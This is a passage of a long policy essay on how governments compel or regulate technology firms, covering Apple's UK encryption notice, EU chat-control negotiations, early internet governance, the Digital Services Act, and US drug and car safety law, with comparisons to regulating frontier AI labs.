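| Ten categories, including backups, photos and notes | Apple | User's devices |
| Fifteen categories, including saved passwords and health data | User's devices | User's devices |
| Mail, contacts and calendars | Apple | Apple |

The police are most interested in backups. By default, a backup includes a key to the messages the user stores in iCloud, so anyone who can open the backup can often read those messages too.

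Britain's Investigatory Powers Act 2016 lets the home secretary give a company a "technical capability notice", which obliges it to build and maintain the ability to carry out warrants. This can include the ability to remove encryption that the company applied. The notice does not itself authorise surveillance (Keenan and Basri, *The Ticker Tape*, 2026). The company can ask for a review and then appeal to the Investigatory Powers Tribunal, which hears national security cases. The company needs the home secretary's permission to reveal that the notice exists.

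Apple reportedly received a government notice in January 2025 seeking access to protected data from users anywhere in the world. The *Washington Post* published the story on 7 February, and two weeks later Apple stopped offering Advanced Data Protection to new users in Britain. Existing users there would have to turn it off themselves because Apple cannot do so remotely, but by November 2026 Apple had still not set a deadline. iMessage and FaceTime stayed end-to-end encrypted in Britain.

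The American government's objections had more effect than Apple's. Tulsi Gabbard, then director of national intelligence, ordered a legal review, and President Donald Trump compared the demand to Chinese practice. On 19 August 2025 Gabbard announced that Britain had agreed to drop it. But the tribunal's judgment, by Carmichael, Chamberlain and Johnson (2026), cites a *Financial Times* report that the Home Office issued another order in September and that the American government was no longer pressing for its withdrawal. The new demand covered only users in Britain, according to *Apple fights the UK's narrowed iCloud backdoor order* (Constantin, 2026), so American pressure had apparently protected Americans but not Britons.

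The tribunal dismissed Apple's first challenge after this change of circumstances, and Apple brought a second in July 2026. In it, Apple disputes whether the 2016 Act lets ministers regulate the security features a company offers, and whether the notice interferes with privacy more than its aim requires. On 19 November the tribunal confirmed that a notice existed, over the government's objection that saying so would harm national security. The judges inferred that the government had authorised the press briefings that revealed it. They expect to hear arguments in the first half of 2027 on whether the notice is lawful.

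### What a firm achieves by withdrawing a feature

It is unclear whether Apple's withdrawal counts as compliance. Martin (2026), in *UK court confirms British government served Apple with secret encryption notice*, writes that Apple seems to have "effectively complied". That description is hard to reconcile with a demand for worldwide access, because data protected by the setting in other countries remained inaccessible. The description fits the later notice better, although Britons who turned the setting on before February 2025 still hold their own keys.

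Because of the withdrawal, the British government can now, with a warrant, obtain readable backups of people who would otherwise have turned the setting on. But those people are also less safe from anyone who breaks into Apple's systems or bribes its staff. Apple did not have to weaken the product it sells elsewhere, and a British criminal who wants stronger protection can store files with another service.

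Under the American export rules of the 1990s, most companies sold the weak version of their products to everybody. Apple can now easily vary a setting by country, which confines the effect of a national demand to one market. It could not ignore the notice the way buyers could ignore the Clipper chip, but withdrawing the feature let it limit the damage without defying the law.

Messaging companies have more leverage when they threaten to leave a country, because an app is useful only if both people in a conversation can use it. In 2023, while Parliament debated a bill that would let a regulator require scanning of private messages, WhatsApp and Signal said they would rather lose their British users than weaken their encryption. Parliament kept the power in the Online Safety Act, but a minister said the regulator would use it only where scanning was technically feasible, so the companies could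 keep their encryption unchanged for the time being.

An AI lab could respond to a national safety requirement in the same way, by withdrawing its model from the country. That would not make the model safer for people elsewhere, and a danger that crosses borders, such as a cyberattack carried out with the model, could still reach the country that imposed the rule.

### The European proposal to scan messages

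In May 2022 the European Commission proposed a law that would let authorities order messaging services to search for child sexual abuse material and for grooming, in which adults approach children online to abuse them. The proposal included end-to-end encrypted messages, which the company's servers cannot read, so the search would have to happen on the user's phone, before encryption or after decryption. Engineers call this client-side scanning. Apple announced a similar system in 2021 and shelved it in 2022 after criticism (Martin, 2026, *Apple launches new legal challenge against UK over iCloud access*).

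Software can find known illegal images by comparing a digital fingerprint of each picture with a list. Finding new images or grooming is harder because the software has to classify material that isn't on the list. Suppose people send a billion pictures a day on one service, and 1,000 of them are new abuse images. Software that catches 90 per cent of these and wrongly flags one innocent picture in 100,000 would report 900 abuse images and about 10,000 innocent pictures a day, so about eleven in twelve reports would be false.

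The EU member states' governments, acting through the Council of the European Union, did not agree on a position until November 2025. By then they had dropped the explicit duty to scan all private messages, according to a campaign site quoted in *EU Council Approves New “Chat Control” Mandate* (Tsai, 2025). Negotiators for the Council, the Commission and the European Parliament have since provisionally agreed to exclude end-to-end encrypted content, according to *Encryption and the scope of voluntary scanning in the EU's Chat Control* (2026).

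Much of the remaining dispute is about voluntary scanning by companies. At least nine governments want companies to be free to search unencrypted messages for known and new child abuse images and for grooming. The European Parliament wants searches only for known images, aimed at particular users and approved in advance. It would also accept compulsory searches on those terms. Meister (2026), in *Trilog zur Chatkontrolle geht in entscheidende Phase*, describes the choice as between letting services scan everyone and making them scan suspects.

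The talks are due to finish on 8 December 2026, but on 2 December the negotiators were still divided on important points (Reuter, 2026, *Zivilgesellschaft warnt vor Ausweitung der Überwachung*). If the talks fail, a temporary law will let companies go on scanning unencrypted messages voluntarily until 3 April 2028. Four and a half years after the Commission's proposal, Europe still has no general duty to scan messages. The temporary law comes close to ratifying existing practice, since it permits searches that companies were already making. Parliament's version would narrow those searches.

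Like companies, nearly 600 security and privacy scientists opposed indiscriminate scanning, in an open letter described by Breyer (2026) in *EU Governments to Greenlight Chat Control 2.0 Mass Scanning mandate*. Parliament would discuss detection only if encryption was protected.

### The evidence on each side

Governments argue that encryption should not stop courts from obtaining evidence of serious crime. The British government compares its powers to a warrant to search a suspect's home, parcel or car. Figures on child abuse give this argument some support. The National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, which collects technology companies' reports in America, received 36.2 million reports in 2023 and 20.5 million in 2024. Some of the fall came from a new way of bundling reports, but the 2024 reports still covered only 29.2 million incidents. Meta, Facebook's owner, began encrypting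 Messenger end to end by default in December 2023, which probably explains part of the difference. However, a report is not a proven crime, and the figures do not show how many investigations failed.

The FBI said that it had failed to open nearly 7,800 locked devices in a year, then admitted in 2018 that it had counted some of them more than once. The *Washington Post* reported that the true number was probably between 1,000 and 2,000. Police can also get round encryption by hacking. In 2020 French investigators broke into EncroChat, an encrypted phone network popular with drug gangs, which had led to 6,558 arrests worldwide by June 2023, according to Europol, the EU's police agency. Hacking carries a risk, because the police must keep quiet about a flaw that criminals could also find.

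Security researchers reply that others can also use any access built for the police. In 2004 and 2005 unknown intruders used the wiretapping functions in Vodafone's Greek network to listen to more than 100 people, including the prime minister. In 2024 American officials found that Chinese hackers had entered US telephone networks and reached systems that carriers use for court-ordered wiretaps. That December the US cybersecurity agency advised senior officials and politicians to use end-to-end encrypted messaging, which the FBI had long complained about.

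These break-ins show that the danger is real, but they happened in telephone networks. Apple already held the keys to most of its customers' backups before the British notice, so a British user faces roughly the same risk that other customers accept by default. A tool for reading messages on every phone would be a bigger step, because there is no such tool to steal yet.

### Powers that did compel cooperation

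Warrants work well against companies that hold the encryption keys, as the FBI found with Farook's backups. The British notice also changed a company's conduct within weeks, before any court ruled on whether the notice was lawful. India's 2021 rules go further in one respect, by requiring large messaging services to identify the first sender of a message when a court or a designated official orders it in a serious case. WhatsApp challenged that rule in court, arguing that it could not trace messages without breaking its encryption.

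China obtained more from Apple than Britain did. Its counter-terrorism law requires internet companies to help the authorities decrypt data, and its cybersecurity law led Apple to move mainland Chinese users' iCloud data to a local operator in 2018. Apple also moved the keys to China, so Chinese police no longer needed to request the data through American courts. If Apple had refused, it could have lost its iCloud business in one of its largest markets, which was also where its suppliers assembled most of its phones.

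## The internet, from public project to private leadership

From the 1960s to the early 1990s, the US government funded much of the research behind the internet, the early networks and many of their first users, and it ran part of the network itself. Between 1995 and 1998 it gave up the main long-distance network, declared that private companies should lead online business, and handed the system of internet names to a private body, with conditions. Governments have since regained some control over companies that own cables or run websites, but much less over the engineers who write the internet's technical rules.

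### The publicly funded network

ARPA, the Pentagon agency that paid for early AI research, also paid for ARPANET, which connected its first four computers in 1969. Vermeer traces the first ideas for the internet to researchers at MIT, the RAND Corporation and Britain's National Physical Laboratory, who developed them independently between 1961 and 1967.

Vinton Cerf and Robert Kahn published the internet's basic design in 1974. It became two protocols, or agreed rules for exchanging data, known together as TCP/IP. Under the Internet Protocol, a computer cuts a file into small packets and labels each with the numerical address of its destination, and every network on the way passes the packets along. Under the Transmission Control Protocol, the receiving computer puts the packets back in order and the sender resends any that went missing. A new network can join by following these rules, obtaining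 some addresses and connecting to one neighbour, so no central exchange has to carry all the traffic.

While the government owned the network, it could order changes to the design. The Defense Department required every computer on ARPANET to switch to TCP/IP on 1 January 1983.

Later in the 1980s the National Science Foundation (NSF) paid for a backbone called NSFNET, a set of fast long-distance lines between regional university networks. The NSF kept most commercial traffic off the backbone but told the regional networks to find paying customers outside the universities to spread the costs. Businesses that wanted to send commercial traffic across the country therefore needed private carriers, which gave those carriers a market. Vermeer says the NSF intended this effect. By April 1995 enough private lines existed for the NSF to close the backbone, and the regional networks bought their connections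 from companies instead. The government gave up its role willingly, after the NSF had spent years preparing to leave.

### The 1997 Framework

On 1 July 1997 the Clinton White House turned the handover into general policy with *A Framework for Global Electronic Commerce*. It acknowledged that public money had helped start the internet but credited companies with most of its growth, and concluded that "the private sector must continue to lead". It said governments should avoid undue restrictions, keep any necessary law simple and predictable, and not assume that the rules for telephones and broadcasting suited the internet. The administration opposed new taxes on internet commerce, tariffs on anything delivered electronically, and technical standards set by governments. President Clinton told the heads of federal agencies to follow these principles (White House, *Weekly Compilation of Presidential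 Documents*, 1997), but his order did not bind Congress or later presidents.

The administration argued in part that online business changed so quickly that a detailed rule would be out of date before officials finished it. It also said openly that it wanted to stop other governments from regulating first. Ira Magaziner, the presidential adviser in charge of the work, called the policy a commitment by government not to act, according to a law firm's newsletter, *Administration Calls For No New Tax Or Regulation Of Internet* (1997).

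The commitment had exceptions. The administration still promoted key recovery for encryption and warned that it would reconsider its approach to privacy if companies failed to protect their customers. It was most worried about data that websites collected from children. Within 16 months of the policy favouring self-regulation, Congress passed a binding rule on this. The Children's Online Privacy Protection Act of October 1998 requires websites to get a parent's consent before they collect personal data from a child under 13.

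On technical standards, the Framework did little more than approve existing practice. The World Wide Web Consortium, which writes the standards for web pages, published a note, W3C (1997), on how closely the government's principles matched its own practice. The Wilson Quarterly later judged that the internet had moved too quickly for the government to keep ahead of it. That describes the technology fairly, but it fits tax and tariff policy less well, because the government could have acted there and chose not to.

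### Standards, names and liability

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) writes most of the internet's core protocols. It began in 1986 as a meeting of government-funded researchers and soon opened to anyone. It has no formal membership. Engineers argue on mailing lists and at meetings until the chair of a working group judges that they broadly agree, and the IETF then publishes the result free of charge as a voluntary standard.

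The US government accepted this arrangement after backing a rival family of protocols, OSI, which engineers had developed through the International Organization for Standardization. The government adopted OSI in 1988, and from 1990 federal agencies had to ask for it when they bought network equipment. Most kept using TCP/IP, which had come out of an earlier federally funded research project. It already worked and came with many of their computers. The government dropped the OSI requirement in 1995. As with the Clipper chip, federal purchasing could not create a market for a product that few people wanted.

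It had far more influence over names. The domain name system turns memorable names into numerical addresses. Each search starts from the root, a short list of the machines responsible for endings such as .com or .uk. Whoever edits that list decides which endings work. In the mid-1990s Jon Postel, a computer scientist at the University of Southern California, oversaw the root under a Defense Department contract. The company Network Solutions registered names under an agreement with the NSF.

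In 1997 a group of engineers and international organisations agreed on a plan to put a new body in Geneva in charge of domain names. The US government opposed it. In January 1998 Postel asked the operators of other root servers to copy the list from a machine he ran instead of from Network Solutions, and eight of the twelve did. Postel reversed the change after Magaziner demanded it.

That June the Commerce Department published its own plan, and the Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers (ICANN), a non-profit company in California, took on the work later in the year. The department expected to give up its role by 2000 but kept the power to approve changes to the root until October 2016. ICANN inherited a technical system and working methods that engineers had developed, but the government chose who would run them and on what terms. The government could make those choices because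 the people who edited the root worked under its contracts.

Congress made a third choice in 1996, when it decided who should be liable for what users post. In 1991 a federal court had found that CompuServe, an online service that did not review its users' posts, was not liable for a defamatory one it didn't know about. Four years later a New York court treated Prodigy as a publisher because it removed some offensive posts. A service that moderated posts could therefore face more legal risk than one that didn't.

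Representatives Christopher Cox and Ron Wyden wrote what became Section 230 of the Communications Act to reverse the Prodigy ruling. The section does not treat a service as the publisher of material that someone else provides, and it protects services that remove objectionable material in good faith. Federal criminal law and intellectual property law still apply. In 1997 a federal appeals court held that the protection continues even after a service learns that a post is defamatory.

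Section 230 overturned the most recent court ruling on the subject, so it was not ratification. Congress also meant to restrict some of what happened online, and the same 1996 law made it a crime to send indecent material to children over the internet. The Supreme Court struck that part down in June 1997, five days before the Framework appeared, but the companies' protection under Section 230 remained.

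### Wiretaps for carriers, none for protocols

By the early 1990s, digital telephone exchanges were making it harder for the police to listen to calls. Congress responded in October 1994 with the Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act, or CALEA. The Act requires telephone carriers to be able to isolate one customer's calls and deliver them to officials who have a court order, without the customer noticing. A court can fine a carrier up to $10,000 a day for disobeying an enforcement order.

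The text of U.S. Congress' *Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act* (1994) made this duty easier to accept:

- Carriers had four years to comply, and Congress authorised $500 million towards the cost.
- Equipment that carriers had installed by 1 January 1995 was exempt until they replaced or greatly changed it, unless the government paid for the work.
- Industry bodies could write the technical standard, and a carrier that followed it met its duty. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) could step in if the standard was deficient.
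- The police could not dictate a particular design or forbid a new feature.

Congress exempted "information services", which included email and other messaging. It also did not require carriers to decrypt a customer's messages unless the carrier had supplied the encryption and held the key. The law therefore gave the police access to telephone lines but not to most of what people would later send over the internet.

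In 2004 the Justice Department, the FBI and the Drug Enforcement Administration asked the FCC to extend CALEA's wiretapping requirements to broadband and internet telephone calls. CALEA let the FCC add a service that replaced a substantial part of local telephone service, and in 2005 the FCC ruled that broadband and internet calls both did. Universities and others sued, pointing out that the FCC had classed broadband as an information service under a different law, exempting it from telephone regulation.

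Two of the three judges in the D.C. Circuit's *American Council on Education v. Federal Communications Commission* (2006) accepted the FCC's reading of CALEA, because the law had a broader definition of a carrier and a different purpose. The third judge, Harry Edwards, wrote that the FCC "apparently forgot to read the words of the statute". Senator Patrick Leahy, CALEA's main sponsor, also objected that the ruling stretched a law for "the telephone system of 1994 to cover the Internet of 2006", CBS News' *White House Wins Wiretap Appeal* reported. Providers had until 14 May 2007 to comply, so officials needed about three years to bring broadband within the law.

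In 1999 the IETF faced the same question of whether to build wiretapping into its protocols. Vermeer describes the outcome as the refusal of a US government request. According to the IETF (2000), however, participants in one of its working groups raised the question while designing a protocol for telephone switches. Telephone companies were used to building in wiretaps, and some of their standards bodies had added the feature, but the IETF never had.

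The IETF's leaders set up a mailing list, which nearly 500 people joined, and then held a debate in Washington at which 29 people spoke. In a show of hands, few strongly supported adding wiretap features and many opposed it, but a large share of the audience abstained. In May 2000 the IETF announced that it would not consider wiretapping requirements when writing standards.

The IETF took no position on whether wiretapping was right. It argued that national laws differed too much for an international body to build them into a protocol. It also thought that extra functions would make systems more complex and so less secure, even when nobody was using them to listen. In its view, existing network tools could already copy unencrypted traffic, and no engineering solution would help when users encrypted their messages themselves. It wanted companies to publish their own interception designs so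 that outsiders could find the flaws. Cisco, a network equipment maker, later published its design, with a note explaining why it was not an IETF standard.

The US government could bind carriers because it knew who they were, and because their switches, cables and customers were in the United States. A carrier could not escape the duty without giving up its business there. The IETF had no customers or revenue, and its contributors lived in many countries. If an American court had ordered them to write a wiretap into a protocol, they could have raised the free-speech objection Bernstein had raised over encryption. Engineers elsewhere could also have published a version without the wiretap, and users could have chosen it.

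The government could also wiretap unencrypted traffic without the IETF's help. CALEA required equipment makers to offer carriers the features they needed at a reasonable price, so makers could build wiretapping into their products instead of relying on the protocol. The IETF's refusal mattered more once services adopted end-to-end encryption, because carriers could then give the police only traffic they could not read.

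### The Digital Services Act

The European Union has made the most extensive attempt by a group of democracies to regain control over large internet companies. It adopted the Digital Services Act in October 2022 and began applying it to the largest services in August 2023. Under the Act, a company that stores users' material is still not liable for illegal content until it knows about it, but the Act adds duties that Section 230 does not contain.

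Online platforms must give people an easy way to report illegal content and to appeal against the removal of their own posts. Platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must also make a yearly assessment of the risks their services create, take reasonable steps to reduce those risks and pay for an independent audit. They must publish an archive of the adverts they carry and give approved researchers access to data. The European Commission enforces these extra duties and can fine a company up to 6 per cent of its worldwide turnover. The maximum fine for Meta, based on its 2024 revenue of about $164.5 billion, would be nearly $10 billion.

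These were the main results by early December 2026:

| Company | Case opened | Subject | Result | Months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | December 2023 | Blue ticks, advert archive, researchers' access | €120 million fine, December 2025 | 24 |
| TikTok | February 2024 | Advert archive | Accepted commitments, December 2025 | 22 |
| AliExpress | March 2024 | Assessing and reducing risks | €550 million fine, July 2026 | 28 |
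| TikTok | April 2024 | Rewards programme in TikTok Lite | Accepted commitments, August 2024 | 4 |
| Meta | April 2024 | Reporting and appeals | Accepted commitments, November 2026 | 31 |
| Temu | October 2024 | Assessing the risk of illegal goods | €200 million fine, May 2026 | 19 |

The three fines come to €870 million. The one on X was the first non-compliance decision under the Act, according to Pingen (2026), *EU Fines X €120 Million in First DSA Non-Compliance Decision*. The Commission found that X's paid blue tick misled users into trusting accounts that might be impostors. X responded by calling for the European Union to be disbanded, according to a report cited in SCL's *European Commission fines X €120 million under the Digital Services Act*, and the Trump administration also criticised the fine. Nearly half of the companies subject to the Act's strictest duties are not American,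 according to EU Law Analysis (2025), though critics say the Act targets American firms. AliExpress and Temu, which received the two larger fines, both have Chinese owners.

TikTok changed its conduct fastest. Within about four months of the Commission opening a case, it made a binding promise to withdraw a programme in its TikTok Lite app that rewarded people for tasks such as watching videos. Facebook and Instagram users in the EU previously needed between 11 and 20 clicks to reach the form for reporting illegal content, and Meta has promised to cut this to two. It will also stop urging people to consult a lawyer before they report something, according to EUbusiness' *Brussels accepts Meta commitments to simplify reporting of illegal content* (2026). Meta could have made these useful improvements at any time, but it promised them only after 31 months of proceedings.

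Temu's case has produced less so far. In October 2026 the Commission accepted the company's plan to analyse its risks properly, measure whether its countermeasures work, and check whether its recommendations help to spread illegal goods. Temu then had four months to produce an interim assessment, according to The Brussels Times' *EU forces Temu to act after €200m fine under European digital law* (2026). Older consumer law brought shoppers more visible changes. In November, after two years of pressure from national authorities, Temu promised to stop showing false "almost sold out" warnings and making people play games before they could shop (European Commission, *Temu commits to complying with EU consumer protection rules*, 2026).

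A duty to assess risks can also produce paperwork without much safety. On 3 December 2026 the European Commission found provisionally that Meta had failed to protect users from scam adverts, which people in the EU had seen billions of times. Meta's first four annual risk reports had identified the danger, yet it remained largely unchanged, according to the Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026). The Commission took more than two and a half years to reach this provisional finding, which Meta can still contest.

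### Successful partnership or lost control

Vermeer suggests the early internet may be a best case for a partnership led by the private sector. The government paid for risky research, became an early customer and left engineers free to experiment. It then withdrew, and the technology spread around the world. On this view, the handover gave the United States an industry that officials could not have designed.

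The opposing view is that the government gave up powers before anyone knew how valuable they would be. Vermeer accepts part of this criticism, saying that a different design for the domain name system might have made it harder for authoritarian governments to censor the internet. Vermeer treats this as an example of the Collingridge dilemma, but concludes only that people with other concerns might have foreseen other risks, not that governments should have kept more control.

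Neither judgement fits every power the government gave up. It regained wiretap access to broadband lines in about three years. It kept its veto over the root for 18 years, then gave it up deliberately. It was already losing control over protocols before the handover, as the failure of OSI showed, and never regained it. Congress could repeal Section 230 with an ordinary law, and has narrowed its protection once in an important way, for sex trafficking in 2018. Politics and the free-speech limits on what could replace Section 230 have been bigger obstacles than any technical difficulty.

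### Whether a government needs to have built the technology

Kim (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Governance Vacuum*, argues that AI breaks with this history. In Kim's account, the state was involved in developing the internet from the start, so it kept useful influence over the protocols and basic design even after companies arrived. Today's leading AI models, by contrast, were built by private labs with private money and for commercial ends, so governments have little influence over the technology and cannot see where it is going.

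The internet's record does not support the claim about influence. US officials had paid for TCP/IP, yet they could not persuade their own agencies to replace it, and public money did not give them a veto over the IETF. CALEA worked best on the telephone network, which private companies, chiefly AT&T, had built. The government had power there because it could make law for companies with equipment and customers in the country. Kim's own preferred model does not support the claim either. In the 1990s governments decided which genetically modified crops could enter the food supply, and who had to show that they were safe, without running the research themselves.

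Public money also supported AI research for decades, so the contrast in origins is smaller than Kim suggests. Kim makes a stronger case that governments can see less of frontier AI than of the internet. The IETF publishes its protocols, and any official with the right training can read them. Frontier labs keep most details of their best models secret, and Kim adds that even the labs do not fully understand what those models can do. A government that regulates the labs therefore has to obtain the kind of information that was freely available to anyone who wanted to regulate the internet.

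In other respects a frontier lab is easier to regulate than the IETF. Like a telephone carrier, it is a company with known managers and paying customers, and it needs very large amounts of computing equipment. Protocol writers are a closer comparison for developers of *open-weight models*, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. A government can fine the company that publishes such a model, but it cannot recall the copies.

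## Medicines and cars: industries built by firms and later bound by law

American companies sold medicines and cars for decades before the federal government set safety standards for either. Both industries must now follow binding safety rules, so a government that starts late can still become strict. The rules for medicines are much stronger, however. A drug company cannot sell a new medicine until officials approve it, while a car company can usually keep selling its existing designs while it fights a proposed standard.

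### The Elixir Sulfanilamide deaths

Under the Food and Drugs Act of 1906, the government could seize adulterated or mislabelled medicines but could not review a product before it went on sale. In 1933, reformers introduced a bill to replace the Act, but it stalled in Congress.

In June 1937 a salesman for the S.E. Massengill Company in Tennessee reported that customers wanted a liquid form of sulfanilamide, an early antibacterial drug that doctors already used safely as tablets and powder. The firm's chief chemist, Harold Watkins, dissolved the drug in diethylene glycol, a chemical normally used as antifreeze (Ballentine 1981, *Taste of Raspberries, Taste of Death*). The company tested the mixture for flavour, appearance and smell, but not for toxicity, and sent out 633 shipments. Diethylene glycol damages the kidneys. Medical journals had already reported the danger, and a few simple animal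 tests would have revealed it. USP, which sets quality standards for medicines, puts the number of deaths at 107, and many of the victims were children with sore throats.

Massengill had broken no law by selling an untested poison. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had the legal power to seize the product only because the company had called it an "elixir" rather than a "solution". The word "elixir" implied that it contained alcohol, which it did not. Nearly all of the FDA's 239 field inspectors and chemists joined the search. They recovered about 234 of the 240 gallons, and the remaining six or so had caused all the deaths.

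President Franklin Roosevelt signed the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act on 25 June 1938, less than nine months after the first reports about the elixir. According to the FDA, the public outcry reshaped the bill's section on drugs and pushed the bill through Congress.

Earlier drug deaths had not been enough to change the law. The FDA's commissioner, Walter Campbell, pointed out that another new drug, dinitrophenol, had killed and blinded people some years before. But the elixir killed its victims within weeks, investigators could trace every bottle to one company, and Congress already had a bill it could amend.

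### How pre-market approval works

The 1938 Act moved the burden of proof from officials to manufacturers. Officials had previously needed to find a legal fault in a medicine that was already on sale. Now the manufacturer had to submit evidence that a new drug was safe, and could not legally sell it without the government's consent. At first an application took effect automatically after a waiting period, normally 60 days, unless the FDA objected. Amendments in 1962 required the FDA's explicit approval instead.

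The burden of proof matters most when nobody knows whether a product is dangerous. Suppose ten companies each have an untested new drug, and one of the ten is poisonous. Under the 1906 law, all ten could go on sale, and officials would identify the poisonous one after it had killed people. Under the 1938 law, none could go on sale until its maker had tested it.

The arrangement also gives companies a reason to produce evidence quickly, because they earn nothing from a drug until they do. The FDA needs enough expertise to judge the tests, but it does not have to run them or discover every danger itself. Some proposals to license AI models are based on this design.

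### Thalidomide and proof of effectiveness

A West German company began selling the sedative thalidomide in 1957. It caused severe malformations in about 10,000 children whose mothers had taken it during pregnancy. The drug never went on general sale in the United States because Frances Kelsey, the FDA's reviewer, repeatedly told the American applicant that its evidence of safety was inadequate. She had still not approved the drug when the German maker withdrew it in November 1961. Ballentine credits the 1938 law with sparing the United States a disaster like those in Germany and Britain.

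Senator Estes Kefauver had spent years investigating drug companies' prices and claims, and his bill was still pending when news of the thalidomide disaster spread in 1962. That October, Congress passed amendments requiring companies to prove that a new drug was effective as well as safe. The amendments were aimed mainly at ineffective drugs, whereas thalidomide was unsafe, and existing law had already kept it off the American market. As in 1938, a disaster won support for a bill that reformers had already written, although most of the victims this time were abroad.

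### The review of older drugs

Congress also told the FDA to check whether the drugs it had approved since 1938 actually worked, as FDA's *Drug Efficacy Study Implementation (DESI)* explains. The agency did not have the staff to do this. In 1966 it contracted with the National Academy of Sciences, whose panels of experts rated the drugs, and in 1968 it set up a process to act on the ratings, according to Camargo's *What are DESI Drugs?*

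The review covered about 3,400 products, sold for a total of more than 16,000 uses. By 1984, 22 years after the law passed, the FDA had found about 2,225 of them effective for at least one use. The other 1,175 or so, about a third, had failed or were still in dispute. These FDA figures are quoted in FDA Law Blog's *A New and Improved (Updated) List of Pending DESI Program Proceedings*, which shows that some cases were still open more than two decades later. The review never reached every older drug, according to RAPS, a professional association for people who work in medical regulation.

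The FDA also passed some drugs on thin evidence. In the early 1970s, a panel examined 14 studies of the oral decongestant phenylephrine. The manufacturer had paid for most of them, and only a few showed any benefit, but the panel still judged the drug effective. It stayed on sale for another 50 years before the FDA announced plans to remove it in November 2024, according to Asimov Press' *Why the FDA Is Slow to Remove Drugs*.

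The same agency applied the same law to old and new drugs, but the companies had opposite incentives. The maker of a new drug loses sales for every month without a decision, while the maker of an old drug keeps selling it. Doctors and patients were also used to the older products. The review illustrates Collingridge's point that control becomes slow and expensive once a technology is established.

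### The charge that approval delays useful medicines

A serious drawback of pre-market approval is that it delays useful drugs. By one estimate, a successful drug takes an average of eight years to go from its first clinical test to approval, and only one in six drugs that enter trials is approved. Patients who could have benefited from a useful drug may die while its maker collects evidence. An official who approves a harmful drug faces public blame, but few people notice when a good drug arrives late, so officials have a reason to be too cautious.

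The economist Sam Peltzman argued in 1973 that the 1962 amendments had cut the number of new drugs by more than half without making the average new drug more effective. If so, patients had lost useful medicines and gained little protection.

Defenders of the law reply that the number of new drugs fell in other countries too, so the amendments cannot explain the whole drop. The review of older drugs also suggests that some of the "missing" medicines would not have worked. Neither point shows that the FDA struck the right balance, but approval times can be shortened. Under pressure from Congress, the agency sped up its reviews, and a 1997 law made faster routes to approval more widely available. Critics then made the opposite complaint. After serious side effects and deaths forced companies to withdraw several drugs, Sidney Wolfe of the campaign group Public Citizen argued in The Scientist's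 *Is the FDA's drug review process breaking down?* that standards had fallen.

### The car safety law of 1966

For about six decades, American car makers decided how well their cars would protect people in a crash. Officials mostly blamed accidents on drivers and left the problem to the states. In 1965 Ralph Nader, a lawyer, published *Unsafe at Any Speed*, which accused the manufacturers of neglecting safety. General Motors hired private detectives to investigate him, and in March 1966 its president apologised before a Senate subcommittee.

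Congress passed the National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety Act unanimously that year, despite the car industry's size and political weight. Carmaking was then the country's largest private industry, and a Senate report estimated that one American in six worked in it or in supplying parts and servicing cars. The legal scholars Mashaw and Harfst, in *From Command and Control to Collaboration and Deference* (2017), also attribute the law to the confidence of the period, when the space programme made ambitious engineering seem achievable.

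The Act created what became the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). The agency could set standards for all new cars, as long as the standards were practicable and objective and met a need for safety. Congress told it to base its first standards on existing ones, which people understood to mean those the government already used when buying its own cars. After that, NHTSA was supposed to make manufacturers develop safety technology they would not have pursued on their own. Congress also gave it power over recalls of defective vehicles, but expected little from recalls.

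### The long fight over automatic protection

In 1967 the government required seat belts in all new cars, but too few people wore them. It therefore proposed devices that would work without any action by the driver. An airbag inflates when a sensor detects a crash. An automatic belt is attached to the door and moves into place around the person when the door closes. The rule, known as Standard 208, went through these stages:

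| Year | Decision | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1969 | Government proposes automatic protection | Car makers resist |
| 1972 | Government requires it in front seats from August 1975 | A court accepts the aim but rejects part of the test method |
| 1974 | Congress bans the ignition interlock, an interim option | Officials extend the deadline by a year |
| 1976 | Transportation Secretary William Coleman suspends the rule | He proposes a trial with up to 500,000 cars |
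| 1977 | His successor, Brock Adams, restores it | Deadlines fall in model years 1982 to 1984 |
| 1981 | The Reagan administration withdraws it | Insurance companies sue |
| 1983 | The Supreme Court rejects the withdrawal | NHTSA has to reconsider |
| 1984 | Government issues a new version | Car makers phase in automatic protection from September 1986 |
| 1991 | Congress orders airbags in both front positions | All new cars must have them after model year 1997 |

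The interlock did the most political damage. It stopped a car from starting until the people in front had fastened their belts, and most manufacturers chose it for their 1974 models. Safety advocates estimated that it could save 10,000 lives a year, but drivers hated it and complained to Congress. Congress banned it, limited warning buzzers to eight seconds, and gave itself a veto over future rules of this kind.

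In 1977 NHTSA had expected 60 per cent of new cars to have airbags, but by 1981 manufacturers planned to meet the restored standard with automatic belts in about 99 per cent. Owners could detach most of these belts and leave them detached, so NHTSA concluded that the rule would cost about $1 billion and might save few lives, and withdrew it. State Farm, a large car insurer, and an association of other insurers challenged the withdrawal. Insurers pay for crash injuries, so the safety campaign had the support of a wealthy industry.

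In *Motor Vehicle Mfrs. Ass'n v. State Farm Mut. Auto. Ins. Co.* (1983), all nine U.S. Supreme Court justices found the withdrawal unlawful. NHTSA had not discussed requiring airbags, the obvious option to consider if detachable belts did not work. The agency could not abandon the whole standard just because manufacturers had chosen a poor way to meet it. The Court wrote that the industry had waged "the regulatory equivalent of war against the airbag" for nearly a decade.

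The justices split five to four over the belts. The majority thought NHTSA had dismissed them too quickly. Belt use in Volkswagen Rabbits was 84 per cent with automatic belts and 34 per cent with ordinary ones, though an interlock discouraged owners from detaching the automatic belts. Justice William Rehnquist, for the minority, accepted NHTSA's doubts about the belts and wrote that a newly elected administration could reasonably weigh costs and benefits differently.

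The Court required the government to give a reasoned explanation for repealing a safety rule, just as for adopting one. It did not order the government to require airbags. The ruling protects rules that an agency has already issued, but it gives little help to people who want a new one.

The 1984 version still let manufacturers choose between airbags and automatic belts. It would also have lapsed if enough states had required people to wear seat belts, which gave the car industry a reason to lobby for such laws. By the early 1990s manufacturers were fitting airbags in large numbers, mainly on the driver's side. The 1991 law therefore seems partly to have confirmed what they were already doing. But Mashaw and Harfst argue that the threat of regulation had driven the airbag's early development, and that hardly anyone bought airbags without a rule. Airbags were in every new car about 28 years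 after the first proposal.

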